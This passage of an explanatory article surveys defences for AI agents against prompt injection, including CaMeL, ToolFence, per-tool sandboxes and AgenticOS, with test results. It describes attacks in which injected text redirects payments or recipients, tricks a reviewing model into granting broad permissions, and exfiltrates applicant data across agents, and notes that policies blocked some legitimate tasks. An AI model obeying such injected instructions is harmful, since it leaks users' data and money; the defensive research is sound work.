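1. A planning model sees the request and the list of tools but none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the text.
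2. The interpreter runs the first step and stores the messages with a label that records where they came from and who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to a second model, which has no tools, and accepts only an email address in return. It labels the address as coming from the messages.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels to a policy. The policy is a short function in Python that allows or refuses the call.

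If someone posts a message telling the agent to send the team's files to an outsider, the message may fool the second model. But that model can only return an address, and the program has no step for sending files, so the worst the model can do is return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy can catch this by refusing any recipient whose address came from text that other people wrote.

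That policy would also block the address if it really were Bob's, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The user would have to supply the address, or someone would have to write a policy that trusts a particular source, such as a staff directory.

CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike the keys in KeyKOS, they describe data and do not grant access. The design is closer to the method Rajani and colleagues proposed for confused deputies, which tracks where data comes from.

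CaMeL would probably have prevented the GitHub leak, because a plan for listing open issues has no step that reads private repositories. It is less suited to a request to fix whatever the issues describe. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar request, to read the user's emails and do the tasks in them. In such cases the user wants the agent to take instructions from other people, and it is hard to say how much of the user's authority each of them should get.

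### How CaMeL has done in later tests

The 2025 evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted prompt injections. According to the summary in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences and lost comparatively little usefulness. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, co-wrote that summary. Later tests confirm the security result on this kind of benchmark but show a greater loss of usefulness. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) report one of these tests in *ToolFence*, where they compared CaMeL with their own system.

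| Test in 2026 | Models | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max, one of four models | 21.2% without CaMeL, 0% with it | 66.3% without CaMeL, 43.1% with it |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Average of five models | 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it | 21.6 percentage points fewer with CaMeL, on a separate benchmark |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 49 of 97 with CaMeL |

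CaMeL can fail at a task in two ways. Its policies may block legitimate work, as they did in at least 17 of the 97 attack-free tasks that Nikolaou and colleagues ran. The planning model may also write a program that doesn't do the job, though this happens less with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies, so the average loss of 21.6 points they measured reflects only the fixed plan. The loss was 13.4 points for their two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

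The planning model has to write code that interprets a tool's results before it has seen any, so the testers had to document the format of every tool's output. Someone has to do this once for each tool. CaMeL is also slow. Li and colleagues measured about 82 seconds per task, compared with six for an unprotected agent. They were testing a rival to their own design, so another team might get a faster time, but the gap is large.

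The near-zero attack rates also need some caution, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test even without CaMeL. This suggests that the benchmark's fixed attacks have become too easy for the best models. But in a large test that Peters-Gill and colleagues cite, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. On a harder benchmark, where attackers spread their instructions over a long task, Li and colleagues found that 35.2% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL with Qwen3-max.

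In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the same gap. The researchers demonstrated it with three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinator, a database reader and a notification sender. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the database contained a prompt injection. The coordinator included the summary in its written request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

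Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the label marking the summary as untrusted did not pass from one agent to the next. *ACLs Don't* had described the same kind of loss in access control lists. The repair sends data between agents separately from instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction whose wording depends on a tool's output. After this change, no attack succeeded, and usefulness fell by only another 3.2 points on average.

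CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so it may stop a task halfway, after some of the effects have already happened. CaMeLoT checks every path through the planning model's program against the rules before the program starts. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and can try to repair the program.

CaMeLoT can also express rules about order, for example that an analyst must approve before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It caught all seven unsafe plans in one experiment, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. Some rules can still be checked only when the program runs, such as those that depend on who can read a shared file at that moment.

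### Authority for a single task

Other designs give the agent new permissions for each task, instead of leaving it with everything its user can do. In Semgrep's proposal, an agent summarising a quarter's reports would request read access to that quarter's directory for five minutes. If one of the reports contained an instruction to delete all files and the agent tried to obey, the file server would reject the request because the agent had no permission to delete anything. Semgrep published this as a suggested change to a protocol that agents use to communicate, without an implementation. An agent could read hostile text before requesting permissions and then request too much, so a policy or a person would have to judge the request.

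Li and colleagues built and tested a more complete system, ToolFence. A language model reads only the user's request and reviewed descriptions of the tools, and turns them into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the allowed source of every sensitive argument and the number of uses allowed. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the list.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient in a particular bill, and a hostile message gives a different account number. A rule that only permits the payment tool would allow the false payment, since the tool and the amount are both right. ToolFence blocks it because the account number didn't come from the bill. It would also block a repeat of the correct payment.

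If the agent needs a step that the list left out, a separate model reviews the step and can add a permission. When Li and colleagues removed this review in one test, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an unprotected agent. When they instead removed the checks on arguments, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24%.

No AgentDojo attack succeeded against ToolFence. With Qwen3-max, the protected agent completed 64.3% of harmless tasks, two percentage points fewer than the unprotected agent, and took about 1.6 times as long. These figures are much better than CaMeL's, but they come from ToolFence's own designers. Attacks spread over a long task still succeeded 29.4% of the time with the same model, partly because attackers sometimes got the reviewing model to grant overly broad permissions by making a harmful action look like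 a necessary step.

In another test, every harmful call that ToolFence wrongly allowed came from one task, in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's. A rule about sources can't detect that the user has been deceived.

Adam and colleagues were more concerned with the tools themselves, which may do things their descriptions leave out. A tool for writing files might also send usage statistics to its developer, which could leak information about a private project. Their design analyses the tool's code to find everything it can do to files and the network, and puts a small sandbox around each of those operations, so that every call comes with its own policy.

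A prototype was tested on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version, and gave the right answer in all six cases. In one scenario, the agent publishes a project that contains a settings file. Publishing it is harmful only if the file includes a secret key. A sandbox with one fixed policy allowed the key to leak, and it also blocked a user-requested change to a startup file.

The experiment is encouraging, but it didn't test the hardest part, writing the policies, because Adam and colleagues supplied the correct policy for every call. They acknowledge that writing policies by hand is laborious and takes expertise, and suggest that a language model could do it. ToolFence shows that this can work, at least on benchmarks. Tool developers would also have to add the small sandboxes to their code, and a user of a remote tool would need proof that the server was running the analyzed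 code.

*AgenticOS* is the most ambitious of these proposals and the least tested. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly engineers at Tencent, call it a "conceptual architecture" and report no working version or measurements. Before an agent starts, it would submit a manifest listing the documents, websites and tools its task needs. The system would then build an environment containing only the matching functions. If the manifest didn't mention the network, the agent would have no function for using it.

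Agents inside AgenticOS could not open arbitrary files or start arbitrary programs, so existing software would not run there without changes. This nearly rules it out for coding agents, whose work is largely running other people's compilers and tests. Zhao and colleagues accept the limitation and propose moving suitable functions over gradually while existing applications keep running elsewhere. Each request would also take longer than an ordinary system call because it would pass through several layers.

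The security analysis assumes that manifests come from a trusted source, even though the agent submits them. Someone would therefore have to check that a manifest for data analysis didn't include more access than the task needed.

### Who approves, and who checks the checker

Per-task permissions could make approval less tiring. A person who reads one request for five minutes' access to a single directory learns more than someone who clicks through 30 separate commands. Zhao and colleagues would have a person confirm high-risk actions, such as transferring money or deploying software, and let the agent do reversible work alone. That seems sensible if the system classifies actions correctly.

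ToolFence mostly replaces the human approver with a model. In one test, it needed 0.9 model reviews per task, compared with 2.8 when a model had to approve every action. Fewer attacks also succeeded than under that approach. The fixed list handled the routine calls, so the reviewer saw only the unusual ones. But unlike the model that writes the list, the reviewer sees proposed actions whose details may come from an attacker.

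In all of these designs, the code that checks the agent's actions becomes a new privileged helper. CaMeL's interpreter calls the tools itself, so an error in its labels could let hostile data through with the user's full authority. In Zhao and colleagues' AgenticOS, one layer would interpret the agent's requests, apply the policies, issue permissions, label data and keep the records. They expect this layer to be more complex than the small kernel below it, and propose dividing it into isolated parts for files, web requests and other functions. They also warn that the component that builds each agent's environment could give agents an undocumented function for opening any file, if someone slipped one into its library.

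A checker of this kind can still be safer than the exceptions it replaces, because it can accept short requests in a fixed format, while a shell accepts almost anything. Its code also stays the same while the agent's behavior varies, so the kind of review SUSE does for root daemons would suit it. The policies are harder to review because they change with every new tool. In ToolFence, a model also writes new policies for each task, and often nobody reads them before the agent starts work.
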